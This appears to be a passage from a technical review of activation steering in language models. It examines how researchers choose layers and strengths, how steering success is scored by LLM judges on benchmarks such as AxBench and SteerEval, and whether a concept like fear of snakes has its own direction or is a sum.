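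3. Find the share of shuffles in which this sum is at least as large as the real one. If the share is below 0.01, count the head as significant for that prompt.

The shuffles leave out the token's weight on itself and its weight on the first token of the text, which usually gets a lot of attention whatever the text is about. The block's score is the share of cases, across all heads and prompts, that are significant. If attention were unrelated to the prefix, about 1% of cases would still be significant by chance, so a score near 0.01 is effectively zero.

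Shuffling corrects for the length of the prefix, but it also makes the test insensitive to heads that concentrate on a single word. Suppose the prefix fills 9 of 27 positions and a head puts all its weight on "marriage". A third of the shuffles will put that weight in the prefix, so the head fails the test by a wide margin. A head that divides its weight equally among prefix tokens passes only if it covers at least four. The score therefore mostly reflects attention to the prefix as a whole, and most of the prefix is the same for every fear.

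### Which blocks score highest

In Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were highest in blocks 5 to 20 and close to zero in the first few and last few blocks. Fears, loved places and moods had similar profiles, while those of experts and personas varied more. Depth alone therefore does not explain why fears were harder in this model, because if the model encoded them at a different depth, their profile should have stood out. However, Davarmanesh and colleagues measured each concept at the token their rule chose, which was usually the opening marker for fears and the closing marker or newline for moods. Fears failed at the closing marker, and their profile there might look different.

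In larger models, the high-scoring blocks were in different places. In Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 blocks, they were mostly towards the front, although loved places and personas had a second group between blocks 65 and 75. In two models from Alibaba's Qwen series, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, they were towards the back. A researcher who learned to steer the middle blocks on the 8-billion-parameter model could therefore choose badly on these larger models.

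To check whether the score identifies useful blocks, Davarmanesh and colleagues steered 25 concepts, five from each class, using only the *k* highest-scoring or the *k* lowest-scoring blocks, for every possible *k*. In both Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, steering the high-scoring blocks generally produced far more successes. But the smaller model did best when all its blocks were steered, while the larger model did best with about 70 blocks and nearly as well with half. Choosing blocks therefore did not contribute to the earlier gains for fears on Llama-3.1-8B.

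In the smaller model, the test also can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of depth. The lowest-scoring blocks are the first and last few, and a vector added at block 31 has only one more block to pass through before the answer. Comparing the high-scoring blocks with the same number of consecutive middle blocks would show whether choosing blocks by score helps beyond choosing them by depth.

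In *DISCO*, Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025) steer the attention heads or the layer where a simple classifier detects the concept most accurately on held-out texts. The classifier compares an activation with the average for texts that show the concept and the average for texts that don't, and picks the nearer one. This builds on earlier work in which steering only the heads with the most accurate classifiers was more effective than steering all of them.

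Their concepts include power-seeking and wealth-seeking. The rule would probably be less useful with the fear prompts, because role-play alone would separate the two sets at almost any block. It might work better if the comparison set contained other fears.

### Too little strength and too much

Steering too weakly leaves the answer unchanged, and steering too strongly makes the model incoherent. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, mapped the range in between by generating 1.4 million steered answers from 150 concepts and 50 everyday prompts on three small models, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. For each combination, they tried 45 strengths with difference-in-means vectors and 18 with the weights of a linear classifier.

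A judge model labelled each answer as under-steered, successful or over-steered. If the question is what machine learning is and the concept is emojis, an under-steered answer explains machine learning without emojis, a successful one explains it with a few, and an over-steered one is a string of emojis. The judge's labels agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample of 600 answers (Cohen's κ = 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level).

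As the strength increased, under-steering became steadily less common and over-steering more common, so the success rate rose and then fell. The position and width of the successful range varied greatly between concepts, and less between prompts. Some concepts went from under-steered to over-steered with a small change in strength, while others could be steered successfully over a broad range.

Averaged over all strengths, difference-in-means vectors succeeded in only 16% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. The scores on the 512-concept benchmark are much higher partly because they count the best answer across several strengths. Concepts about surface form, such as writing in capitals, are easy to describe but were the hardest to steer, with success rates of 9% to 12%, compared with 20% to 27% for personas, topics and other abstract concepts.

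Given these results, some fears may have failed because the usable range fell between or outside the strengths tested. Davarmanesh and colleagues used the same list of strengths for all five classes. They chose the lowest strength to make the answer differ from an unsteered one, and the highest to make the model's answers incomplete or incoherent. A list that suits most concepts can miss the range for a few. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, the extra strengths in the repeated hard-label test barely changed the score for fears.

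### Why the numbers do not compare across models

The strengths that Davarmanesh and colleagues used with soft labels differ more than twentyfold between models.

| Model | Blocks steered | Strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2–32 | 0.55 to 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2–80 | 0.40 to 0.58 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2–80 | 0.44 to 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2–48 | 6 to 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2–64 | 15 to 21 |

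This doesn't mean that Qwen models resist steering. Each vector has length 1, so the strength is a distance in activation space, and its effect depends on how long the activations are. A push of 1 changes an activation of length 10 considerably but hardly affects one of length 200. The typical length can also differ between blocks of one model, so the same strength can be a large push at some blocks and a small one at others.

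The number of steered blocks also matters, because later blocks receive the pushes from earlier ones. If all the vectors pointed the same way and nothing cancelled them, a strength of 0.55 at 31 blocks would add up to about 17. Davarmanesh and colleagues tried strengths only up to 4 when they steered a subset of blocks in Llama-3.1-8B, which would add up to 16 across four blocks. Their results for very small subsets may therefore understate what those blocks can do.

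Fan and colleagues found similar differences between extraction methods. On the Qwen and Gemma models, classifier weights needed about 20 times the strength that difference-in-means vectors did. On the Llama model, classifier weights needed less than a twentieth of the strength they needed on Qwen and Gemma. Fan and colleagues did not scale their vectors to a common length, so some of this variation may reflect differences in length.

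One remedy is to express the strength as a fraction of the typical activation length, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with Claude. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) propose another, the centroid unit, in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*. They average the activations for 500 statements that express a personality trait and for 500 that express its opposite, then use half the difference between the two averages as the vector. A strength of 1 then moves an activation from the midpoint between the two averages to the average for the trait, whatever the model or layer.

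They raised the strength in whole units until the text became less fluent, which mainly meant that the average score from a small fluency classifier fell below 95% of the unsteered level. They argue that short, fixed lists of strengths can miss the best setting, which may be thousands of raw units away. In 11 of 14 models, steering with their vectors brought out the traits more strongly than an established prompting method, although prompting had done better in an earlier study with similar vectors. They attribute the reversal to the better search, but they also changed other details, such as adding the vector only to the answer's tokens.

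The effect of steering grew almost in proportion to the strength, up to the best setting. Blas and colleagues fitted straight lines to 130 series of measurements. *R*², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was at least 0.85 for 89% of the series and at least 0.95 for 48%. The 0.85 threshold is lenient, because even a curve that rises with the square of the strength would have an *R*² of 0.93 over the ten strengths they used. Still, the effect usually rose smoothly, without the sudden jump that Jeong saw in GPT-2.

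The best strengths could also be surprisingly large. For openness in Gemma 3 12B, the best setting was 8 centroid units, or eight times the distance from the midpoint to the average trait statement. Moving an activation this far probably takes it well outside the range of ordinary text about the trait. The model still wrote fluently, but success at this strength is only weak evidence that the model normally represents the trait along that line.

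### Predicting the outcome from the first tokens

Testing many strengths takes a lot of work because the model has to write a full answer for each one and a judge has to read it. Fan and colleagues trained a predictor that needs only the first six tokens of an answer. The steered model writes these tokens, and the unsteered model then processes the same text, so any difference in the activations comes from steering. The predictor uses measurements from several layers and token positions, including the size of the difference and its cosine similarity with the steering vector.

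For difference-in-means vectors, the predictor reached a macro-F1 of about 0.80 on concepts from its training data and 0.72 on 30 new concepts. Macro-F1 is an average score across the three outcomes that penalises both false alarms and missed cases, with a maximum of 1. The predictor identified 87% to 93% of over-steered answers but misclassified 20% to 37% of successful ones as under-steered.

The first two tokens supplied more than 75% of the information the predictor used. The direction in which the activations moved was more informative than the distance, so a push that later layers deflect from the intended direction is a better sign of failure than a small one.

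Trying the most promising strengths first, up to 20 per case, achieved about 98% of the success rate of trying them all while generating 11% as many tokens. But the predictor can only help if the vector works at some strength. Researchers have looked at the examples a vector came from to predict whether it is likely to work at all.

### Agreement and separation in the training examples

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about a different behavior or attitude of an AI assistant. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat each of 250 training questions twice, first with the answer that showed the behavior and then with the opposite answer, and subtracted the second layer-13 activation from the first. The steering vector is the average of these differences, a method called difference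 in means. They then measured whether adding it made the model favor the answer that showed the behavior on 500 new questions.

Steering worked on average, but it moved about a third of the answers in the wrong direction. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Two properties of the training activations predicted which datasets steering would work well on.

The first is agreement, which measures how closely the individual differences *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ align with their average *d̄*:

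agreement = (1/*n*) [cos(*d*₁, *d̄*) + … + cos(*d*ₙ, *d̄*)],

where cos is the cosine similarity. The table gives two invented sets of four differences, all of length 5.

| Set | Differences | Average | Cosines | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | (4, 3), (4, −3), (5, 0), (5, 0) | (4.5, 0) | 0.8, 0.8, 1, 1 | 0.9 |
| Scattered | (3, 4), (3, −4), (5, 0), (−5, 0) | (1.5, 0) | 0.6, 0.6, 1, −1 | 0.3 |

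Both averages point along the first axis, so after scaling to length 1 they would give the same steering vector. But in the scattered set, that vector matches the first two differences poorly and points exactly opposite to the last. If each difference shows the change that its own example needs, steering would push the last example the wrong way.

The scattered differences also cancel when averaged. They are typically 3.3 times as long as their average, compared with 1.1 times for the consistent set. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that this ratio was near 2 for the most steerable of the real datasets and above 4 for the least. If all the differences have the same length, agreement is 1 divided by the ratio, so these figures correspond to agreement of roughly 0.5 and less than 0.25. Even the most steerable datasets were therefore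 far from having one shared direction.

The second property is how well the vector separates the two groups of activations. To measure it, Braun and colleagues project every activation onto the steering vector and calculate

*d*′ = |*m*₊ − *m*₋| / √((*s*₊² + *s*₋²)/2),

where *m*₊ and *m*₋ are the average projections with and without the behavior, and *s*₊ and *s*₋ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 3 and 1 and both standard deviations are 1, *d*′ is 2 and the groups overlap only moderately. With standard deviations of 4, *d*′ falls to 0.5 and they overlap almost completely. Datasets with higher *d*′ had larger steering effects and fewer answers that moved the wrong way.

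Braun interprets poor agreement and separation as signs that one direction cannot represent the behavior well. But the experiments covered only one model and one layer, so they could have missed a direction that works. The fears on the 512-concept benchmark show that results can depend heavily on where the researcher reads the activation. Braun and colleagues also tried seven formats for the training prompts, some with added instructions or worked examples, and none was clearly better than the rest.

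That comparison also showed that agreement can be a poor predictor of steering. Formats with instructions or worked examples produced differences that agreed more closely with one another, but the resulting vectors did not steer better, probably because every difference contained the effect of the same added text. High agreement can therefore result from similar training prompts, even if the model doesn't represent the behavior consistently.

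### Applying the predictors to moods and fears

None of these studies compared moods with object-directed fears on agreement or separation. Braun and colleagues tested multiple-choice behaviors, and Blas and colleagues tested broad personality traits. Fan and colleagues considered borrowing concepts from an existing benchmark but decided many were too specific for a wide range of prompts. Davarmanesh and colleagues tested both moods and fears but did not report either measure.

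Calculating agreement for the benchmark would take little compute because it requires no steered answers. A researcher would run each statement with and without the prefix and compare the differences at each of the four final tokens. If fears fail at the closing marker because their effects there are inconsistent, agreement at that marker should be lower for fears than for moods, and agreement for fears should rise at the opening marker.

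But the shared prefix could hide the problem, as the added instructions did for Braun and colleagues. In the earlier example, the role-play and fear parts of the contrast are each three times as long as the object and link parts. If the object (marriage) and link parts were absent for half the statements and twice as strong for the other half, agreement would still be 0.96. Separation would also look excellent, again because of the role-play.

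For fears, a better version would subtract the activation for a prompt with another fear's prefix, instead of the activation for the unprefixed prompt. This would cancel most of the role-play and general fear. How closely the remaining differences agree would show whether the object has a consistent effect. For moods, the equivalent would be to subtract the activation for another mood, such as "overjoyed" from "irritated".

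Across the 36 datasets in Braun's results, the activation differences varied more in direction where steering failed, while their lengths varied by about the same proportion whether it worked or not. If fears follow the same pattern, the main obstacle to extracting them would be that the prefix moves activations in different directions for different statements, rather than that it moves some much further than others.

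## Scoring the steered answers

The percentages for moods and fears all come from one language model's yes-or-no judgements of another's very short answers, so the test could account for part of the gap between classes.

### From single answers to a class score

Every class has its own five questions, each followed by a request to answer in 20 words or less. The steered model answers each question at every steering strength on the list. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, scores each answer 1 if it shows the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The concept's score is the average of its best result for each of the five questions.

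The table gives invented judgements for one concept, a fear of marriage. The questions paraphrase the five in the answers that Davarmanesh and colleagues published for fears, and the steering strengths are the ones they used with hard labels on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Question | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scariest thing in the world | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
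| Something you hope never happens to you | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The form a fear would take in your sleep | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A movie villain based on your worst fear | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A fear-themed amusement park ride | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the five questions have a successful answer at some strength, so the score is 60%. But only 4 of the 30 answers (13%) earned a point, and using the same strength for all five questions would give a score of at most 40%.

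The score for a class is the average over its concepts. Davarmanesh and colleagues sometimes treat this average as a share of concepts, as when they write that about 75% of fears were steered successfully with vectors from the opening marker. The exact figure, 74.5%, is an average score. The model could have passed all five questions for 74.5% of fears and none for the rest. It could also have scored 0.8 on 72.5% of fears and 0.6 on the others, without passing all five questions for any fear. High averages are less ambiguous. For soft labels to reach 91.5%, at least 57.5% of fears must have had a perfect score, because the next highest possible score is 0.8.

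### What earns a point

Davarmanesh and colleagues published example answers without the judge's scores, but some of the scores are easy to predict. For a fear of mushrooms, an answer about a little mushroom with a wavy cap should get a point, and an answer about a snake with glowing eyes should not.

Other answers are harder to judge. The better answer for a fear of bacteria mentions tapeworms, which aren't bacteria, but it describes them as microscopic and is clearly about infection. In the shower answer for a fear of bathing, the speaker dreads a clogged drain. For a fear of speed, the speaker in Llama-3.3-70B's answer hopes never to have to drive on the highway, which fits the fear but doesn't mention speed. The judge must score each of these 0 or 1, so a class score depends partly on how loosely the judge interprets the object.

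The judge has more latitude when scoring moods than fears, because many kinds of answer can sound irritated or playful. If GPT-4o scores too leniently, that would inflate the scores for moods more than those for fears. Davarmanesh and colleagues don't report how often human readers agree with its judgements on this benchmark.

The judge also gives no separate score for fluency, even though the lists include strengths high enough to make answers incoherent. When Qwen2.5-32B was steered with hard labels towards a fear of numbers, its answer included "Numbers & Dark Rooms = PanicMax!", which shows the fear but is barely an answer. The 20-word limit also leaves little room for an answer to become incoherent, so a vector that passes here might still ruin a full page of text.

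### The best of several tries

Keeping the best result for each question inflates the score by chance. If every answer had an independent 5% chance of earning a point by accident, at least one of six answers would earn a point 26% of the time, and at least one of ten would do so 40% of the time. Answers at similar steering strengths resemble one another, so the actual effect should be smaller.

For fears, the low scores limit how much luck could contribute. With principal component analysis at the closing marker, fears scored only 4.6% on the same questions with six steering strengths. Even if all those hits were lucky, ten strengths would give less than 8% at the same rate, so luck can't explain a score of 91.5%.

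There is no such limit for moods, whose lowest score with any of the five methods at any fixed token was 49.6%. Even the vectors behind that score may have captured much of the mood, or the judge may accept many ordinary answers as "curious" or "blunt". Scoring the model unsteered, or steered with vectors unrelated to the mood, would help to separate these possibilities. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes a control of the second kind. It shuffles the training examples into two random groups and subtracts one group's average from the other's, which gives a vector made in the usual way but without the concept.

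Researchers can also avoid choosing the strength after seeing the results. With five questions, they could pick the strength that works best on four, score the fifth at that strength, and repeat this for each question. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) is stricter and tests each steering method at one fixed setting across scenarios, which better indicates how a vector would perform in use. The lenient rule is more defensible for testing whether a steering direction exists, since one strength that reliably produces the fear is enough.

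### Questions that supply the fear

The fear questions already ask about fear, so a vector that represents marriage but not the fear of it might pass, as the analysis of the training prompts suggested. Questions in other classes reveal less about the target concept. For example, one question about loved places asks which skill the model would like to master instantly. When steered towards Copenhagen, Llama-3.1-8B chose fluent Danish. The question doesn't mention places, so the connection to the city had to come from the vector.

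A researcher could find out what a fear vector contains by adding questions that mention the object without suggesting that it is frightening. The table shows the expected answers when the model is steered with each of three vectors, if each vector has only the effect its name suggests.

| Vector | "What is the scariest thing in the world?" | "A friend is getting married. Will you come?" |
|---|---|---|
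| Fear in general | Names some other danger | Sounds anxious about the wedding |
| Marriage in general | Names marriage | Accepts happily |
| Fear of marriage | Names marriage | Sounds anxious about the wedding |

Only the last vector passes both tests. The vector for marriage in general could come from the prefix "Personify someone who is reading about marriage". If that vector scored about as well as the fear vector on the five questions, the published scores would be weak evidence that the fear vector captures fear.

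Two further controls would be easy to run. One is to steer with the vector for a fear of snakes and ask the judge whether the answers show a fear of marriage. This would show how often the judge gives credit for fear without the right object. The other is to put the original prefix before the five questions without steering. If the prompted model failed on the same fears as the steered one, the vectors would probably not be the cause, because they came from prompts with that prefix.

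### AxBench: detection and steering apart

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) avoided some of these weaknesses and used more varied concepts. It took 500 concepts from the feature labels of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many features, few of which are active at once. Another model wrote the labels, and *WAQS* (2026) gives the example "references and citations within text". Wu and colleagues say such labels often describe individual tokens and miss high-level abstractions, so most of the concepts are narrow in a different way from a fear of snakes.

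They used two of Google's models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and extracted vectors from two layers of each. For every concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that incorporate the concept, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary ones. The concept therefore appears in the answers, whereas in the fear recipe it appears only in a prefix. But because different models wrote the two sets, the difference between them also includes whatever distinguishes GPT-4o-mini's writing from Gemma's.

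For detection, each method scored new texts by how strongly they showed the concept. To make the task harder, some of the texts without the concept used a related word in another sense. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

The steered model followed general instructions unrelated to the concept. A judge rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of the three. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5. A single 0 makes the overall score 0, so an incoherent answer scores 0 even if it strongly expresses the concept. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on ten instructions per concept, using five of the instructions to choose the strength and the other five to score it.

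| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Difference in means had the highest average for detection, although its lead over the linear classifier and ReFT-r1 was not statistically significant. These results are good evidence that hundreds of narrow concepts are linearly readable, but a classifier that only counts words reached 0.914, so much of the task requires no understanding of the concept. The F1 score for difference in means also fell from at least 0.90 to between 0.71 and 0.79 when only about 1% of the texts contained the concept, as might happen in ordinary use.

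The methods ranked very differently on steering than on detection. The linear classifier detected concepts as well as difference in means but steered less than half as well. Good detection therefore doesn't guarantee good steering, even with the same concepts, models and training data, as the example of "cat" and "happy" suggested.

The steering scores should be compared with the score for unsteered answers, which sometimes contain the concept by chance. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports an unsteered score of about 0.16 across 50 concepts and three models. Wu and colleagues tested under different conditions, but if the figure is roughly right for their models, difference in means scored only slightly better than no steering, and the linear classifier scored worse than no steering.

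Like difference in means, ReFT-r1 adds a single vector, but it trains that vector to detect the concept and to make the model write the example answers. At layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, ReFT-r1 scored 0.633, compared with 0.297 for difference in means and 0.698 for prompting. So the layer often had a better steering vector for a concept than the one difference in means produced. On Gemma-2-9B, however, ReFT-r1 still scored far below prompting.

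The low score for difference in means also can't be compared with its 75.6% on fears with tokens chosen by attention. Davarmanesh and colleagues steered nearly every block, asked questions that invite the concept, and counted the answer at the best strength for each question. Wu and colleagues steered one layer, gave unrelated instructions, and scored new answers at a strength already chosen. In the example from *WAQS*, the concept is citations and the instruction is to create a web scraper. With the difference-in-means vector, the answer begins by explaining web scraping, without citations. An equally demanding test for a fear of marriage would ask the model to write a web scraper and check whether the answer mentions marriage.

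### Prompting as the standard to beat

The prompts that beat every steering method on AxBench were more elaborate than the prefix about marriage. An LLM wrote a separate prompt for each concept. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeated the procedure, using GPT-4o-mini to write the prompts. They averaged 93 tokens and scored 1.079 on Gemma-2-9B, almost the same as the 1.075 that Wu and colleagues reported for one layer's concepts.

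Later work has narrowed the gap. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that a steering prompt changes the activations a lot at some tokens of an answer and barely at others, whereas ordinary steering pushes every token equally. They therefore trained a small function that sets the steering strength for each token from its activation, while keeping the direction fixed at each steered layer. They report that this method compares favourably with prompting on AxBench. Their result suggests that ordinary steering sometimes fails because it applies the vector at the wrong tokens, even if the direction is right.

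Other results depend on how the comparison chooses settings. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the low ranking of sparse autoencoders. It chooses among 20 strengths separately for each feature, which gives autoencoders an advantage over prompting, which has no strength to choose. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) guards against this advantage by choosing the training setting for each concept from results on the other 499. Under that rule, a trained module called a shift adapter scored 0.867 on Gemma-2-2B, close to the 0.914 scored by LoRA, a common fine-tuning method.

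Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods on 500 concepts of the same kind and also measured damage to knowledge, reasoning, safety and fluency. On both Gemma models, any steering method that expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting also caused more damage overall. Heyman and Vandeputte's method, for example, produced high concept scores on Gemma-2-9B but worsened results on the other measures. The two findings are compatible, because the only side effects AxBench measures are losses of fluency and relevance.

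*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tried requiring a minimum rating for fluency and relevance. Once the minimum rose above 1.2, the gains from steering fell sharply, especially for the methods with the strongest effects. The 512-concept benchmark has no such minimum, so some of its highest scores may depend on answers that would fail a stricter test.

### SteerEval: from intent to exact wording

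In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested narrowness more directly with a benchmark called SteerEval. It specifies each goal at three increasingly strict levels: what to express, how to express it, and which exact words or symbols to use.

| Domain | What to express | How to express it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | High enthusiasm | Celebratory emphasis | Includes "hooray" |
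| Personality | Autonomy | Self-directed choice | Includes "self-authored" |
| Language features | More redundancy | Immediate paraphrase | Includes "(i.e.," |

Each level of each domain has eight concepts. For every concept, Xu and colleagues provide 70 training questions, each with a matching answer and an opposite one, worded as similarly as possible. They choose the steering strength on five other questions and test it on 30 more, using GPT-4.1-mini to rate the concept in each answer from 0 to 4. These are the concept scores for sentiment on Gemma-2-9B.

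| Method | What to express | How to express it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.00 |
| Zero-shot prompting | 2.87 | 3.15 | 2.57 |
| Difference in means | 2.79 | 2.83 | 0.07 |
| RePS | 3.27 | 2.75 | 1.65 |

Difference in means nearly matches prompting at the broadest level and then falls from 2.79 to 0.07, while zero-shot prompting, which gives instructions without examples, stays above 2.5. Xu and colleagues conclude that control often degrades as the target becomes more specific, but for difference in means the drop is sudden. Specifying how to express the sentiment did not lower the score, and almost all of the drop came when particular wording was required. Llama-3.1-8B shows the same pattern, with scores of 2.64, 2.43 and 0.00.

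The judge is unlikely to be the cause. Xu and colleagues compared its ratings with human ratings on 432 answers and found the closest agreement for exact wording (a rank correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.81 at the broadest level). This also fits the suspicion that judging a mood leaves more room for disagreement than checking for an object.

Like difference in means, RePS adds one vector at one layer, but it learns the vector by training on the pairs of answers. It scored 1.65 on exact wording for sentiment and 2.34 for personality, where difference in means scored 0.05. At least some of the required words therefore had a usable steering direction in the model's representations that difference in means did not find.

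One possible reason is dilution. Wu and colleagues describe a version of difference in means that averages activations over all the tokens in the examples. If "hooray" is one token in a 50-token answer, the activation at that word contributes only a small part of the average. Steering then adds the resulting vector at every position, although the word needs to appear only once. Both problems are smaller for a mood, because it can affect the whole answer. This explanation is a conjecture, and it applies less directly to the fear vectors, which come from a single token near the end of the prompt.

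SteerEval also does not isolate the effect of narrowness. Xu and colleagues note that finer targets appear less often in natural text, so the level with exact wording is rarer as well as more specific. They do not claim to have found the best possible tuning for every concept, especially at the two finer levels.

### What "narrow" means in each test

All three benchmarks include concepts that one could call narrow, but they place different demands on a vector.

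A fear of snakes is narrow because the emotion has a specific object. The answer must connect the two, though on the 512-concept benchmark the question already supplies the fear. Any wording that makes the object recognisable can count. AxBench concepts are narrow topics or features of text, such as citations, with no emotion attached. The vector has to introduce them into an answer about something else without spoiling it. SteerEval's finest level requires a particular string of characters, so an answer that expressed enthusiasm with "Hurrah" instead of the required string would fail.

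Results for one kind of narrowness may not hold for another. If steering fails to make a model say "hooray", that is only weak evidence that the model lacks a direction for a fear of snakes. Similarly, a score of 91.5% on fears doesn't show that steering can control exact wording or bring up a narrow topic that the question doesn't lead to.

Even within the 512-concept benchmark, moods and fears are tested with different questions, so narrowness isn't the only difference between them. A cleaner test would keep the five fear questions, token, labels and strengths the same and vary only how specific the object is, for example from animals to snakes to adders. If scores fell at each step, narrowness would be a plausible cause. If they stayed level, the difficulty would more likely come from attaching an object to an emotion, or from how the procedure extracts that combination.

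## Testing whether a fear of snakes has its own direction or is a sum

A single vector per block can make Llama-3.1-8B express most of the fears on the 512-concept benchmark, but this doesn't show what those vectors consist of. The vector for a fear of snakes could be the sum of a vector for fear in general and a vector for snakes. It could be a separate direction that the model learned for this fear alone, with no systematic relation to its vectors for fear or snakes. Or it could come from a binding code, a rule that combines an attitude with an object and records that the two belong together.

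These possibilities differ in the link *l*, the part of the training contrast that fear and the object don't explain. If a fear of snakes is a sum, the link is zero. If each fear has its own direction, the link is a different vector for each fear and can't be predicted from the parts. If the model uses a binding code, the link also differs between fears but follows the same rule for all of them.

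### Why a plain sum is ambiguous

A sum can represent a single fear, but when someone has two attitudes, it doesn't specify which object each one is about. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas give the example of a model that represents a scene by adding a duck vector to a capybara vector. A duck on a capybara then has the same representation as a capybara on a duck.

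The same thing happens with attitudes. Suppose a model represents fear as (1, 0), love as (0, 1), snakes as (2, 1) and dogs as (1, 3). Someone who fears snakes and loves dogs then has the activation

(1, 0) + (2, 1) + (0, 1) + (1, 3) = (4, 5).

Someone who fears dogs and loves snakes has the same four vectors, and therefore the same sum, as someone who fears snakes and loves dogs. No later block could compute from the sum (4, 5) which animal the person fears. More dimensions would not help, because vectors have the same sum in any order.

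In 1990 Paul Smolensky proposed the tensor product representation, a code that avoids this ambiguity. It multiplies every number in the attitude vector by every number in the object vector and keeps all the products. Fear of snakes becomes (1×2, 1×1, 0×2, 0×1) = (2, 1, 0, 0), and love of dogs becomes (0, 0, 1, 3). Adding up each person's pairs now gives a different result for each person.

| Person | Plain sum | Product code |
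|---|---|---|
| Fears snakes, loves dogs | (4, 5) | (2, 1, 1, 3) |
| Fears dogs, loves snakes | (4, 5) | (1, 3, 2, 1) |

In this example, the first two numbers of the product code always hold the feared object, and the last two hold the loved one.

The products take up a lot of space. Two vectors of 4,096 numbers, the length of an activation in Llama-3.1-8B, have about 16.8 million products. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) therefore uses a variant in which a further matrix squeezes the products into a single vector of ordinary length. For a fixed attitude, the result depends linearly on the object vector (apart from a constant), so the whole procedure amounts to multiplying the object vector by a matrix. The activation for someone who fears snakes and loves dogs is then

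*A*_fear *s* + *A*_love *d*,

where *s* and *d* are the vectors for snakes and dogs.

Wattenberg and Viégas compare each matrix in this form to a slot where a model can store information and retrieve it later. A concept therefore has several vectors, which they call echoes. Snakes would have one vector as an object of fear and another as an object of love. A classifier might learn to detect one echo while the model's behavior depends mainly on another, so the best vector for detecting snakes could be a poor one for steering.

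Separate directions also avoid the ambiguity, because the model would add its vector for "fears snakes" to its vector for "loves dogs", and neither vector appears in the sum for someone who fears dogs and loves snakes. The argument therefore counts only against plain sums, and only where a model has to represent both attitudes in one activation.

### How many directions fit in 4,096 dimensions

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) argues that giving every combination of a word and a grammatical position its own concept would require far too many concepts and would fail to capture how the combinations are related. Both objections would also apply to giving every pair of an attitude and an object its own direction, but the objection about numbers is weaker than it sounds.

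A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions that are exactly perpendicular. It has room for far more if they can be slightly off. Two random directions in *d* dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√*d* in size, which is 1/64, or 0.016, when *d* is 4,096. The chance that the similarity exceeds some limit *c* in either direction is at most

2e^(−*dc*²/2).

A set of *N* random directions contains fewer than *N*²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs over the limit is less than *N*²e^(−*dc*²/2). If this bound is 1 or less, at least one set of *N* directions has no such pair. Solving for *N* shows that at least e^(*dc*²/4) directions fit.

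| Largest cosine similarity allowed | Smallest angle between directions | Number certain to fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 84° | 28,000 |
| 0.15 | 81° | 10 billion |
| 0.20 | 78° | 600 quadrillion |

A model that represents 100 attitudes and 10,000 objects would need a million directions to give each attitude-object pair its own. These would fit with no two directions having a cosine similarity above 0.12.

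Nearly perpendicular directions interfere with one another. If 50 concepts are active at equal strength along random directions, reading one of them by projection picks up noise of about √50/64 = 0.11 from the others, compared with a signal of 1. That is tolerable, but the noise grows as more concepts become active. Wattenberg and Viégas assume that only a few features are active at once. Under that condition, lack of room is not an argument against separate directions.

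A better objection to separate directions is that a model could learn one for fear of adders only from texts about people who fear adders. With a binding code, it could represent that fear using what it knows about fear and about adders. A prefix can also describe a character who fears something that nobody in the training text fears. If the model can play that character convincingly, it must have put the fear together from its parts while reading the prompt. It could still have separate directions for common fears, such as fear of snakes.

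### Why steering one fear at a time cannot decide

Davarmanesh and colleagues extract each fear vector separately. For snakes, this gives one fixed vector per block, whether the model uses a sum, a separate direction or a binding code. If steering with these vectors makes the model mention snakes, later blocks respond to them, but this doesn't show which of the three they came from.

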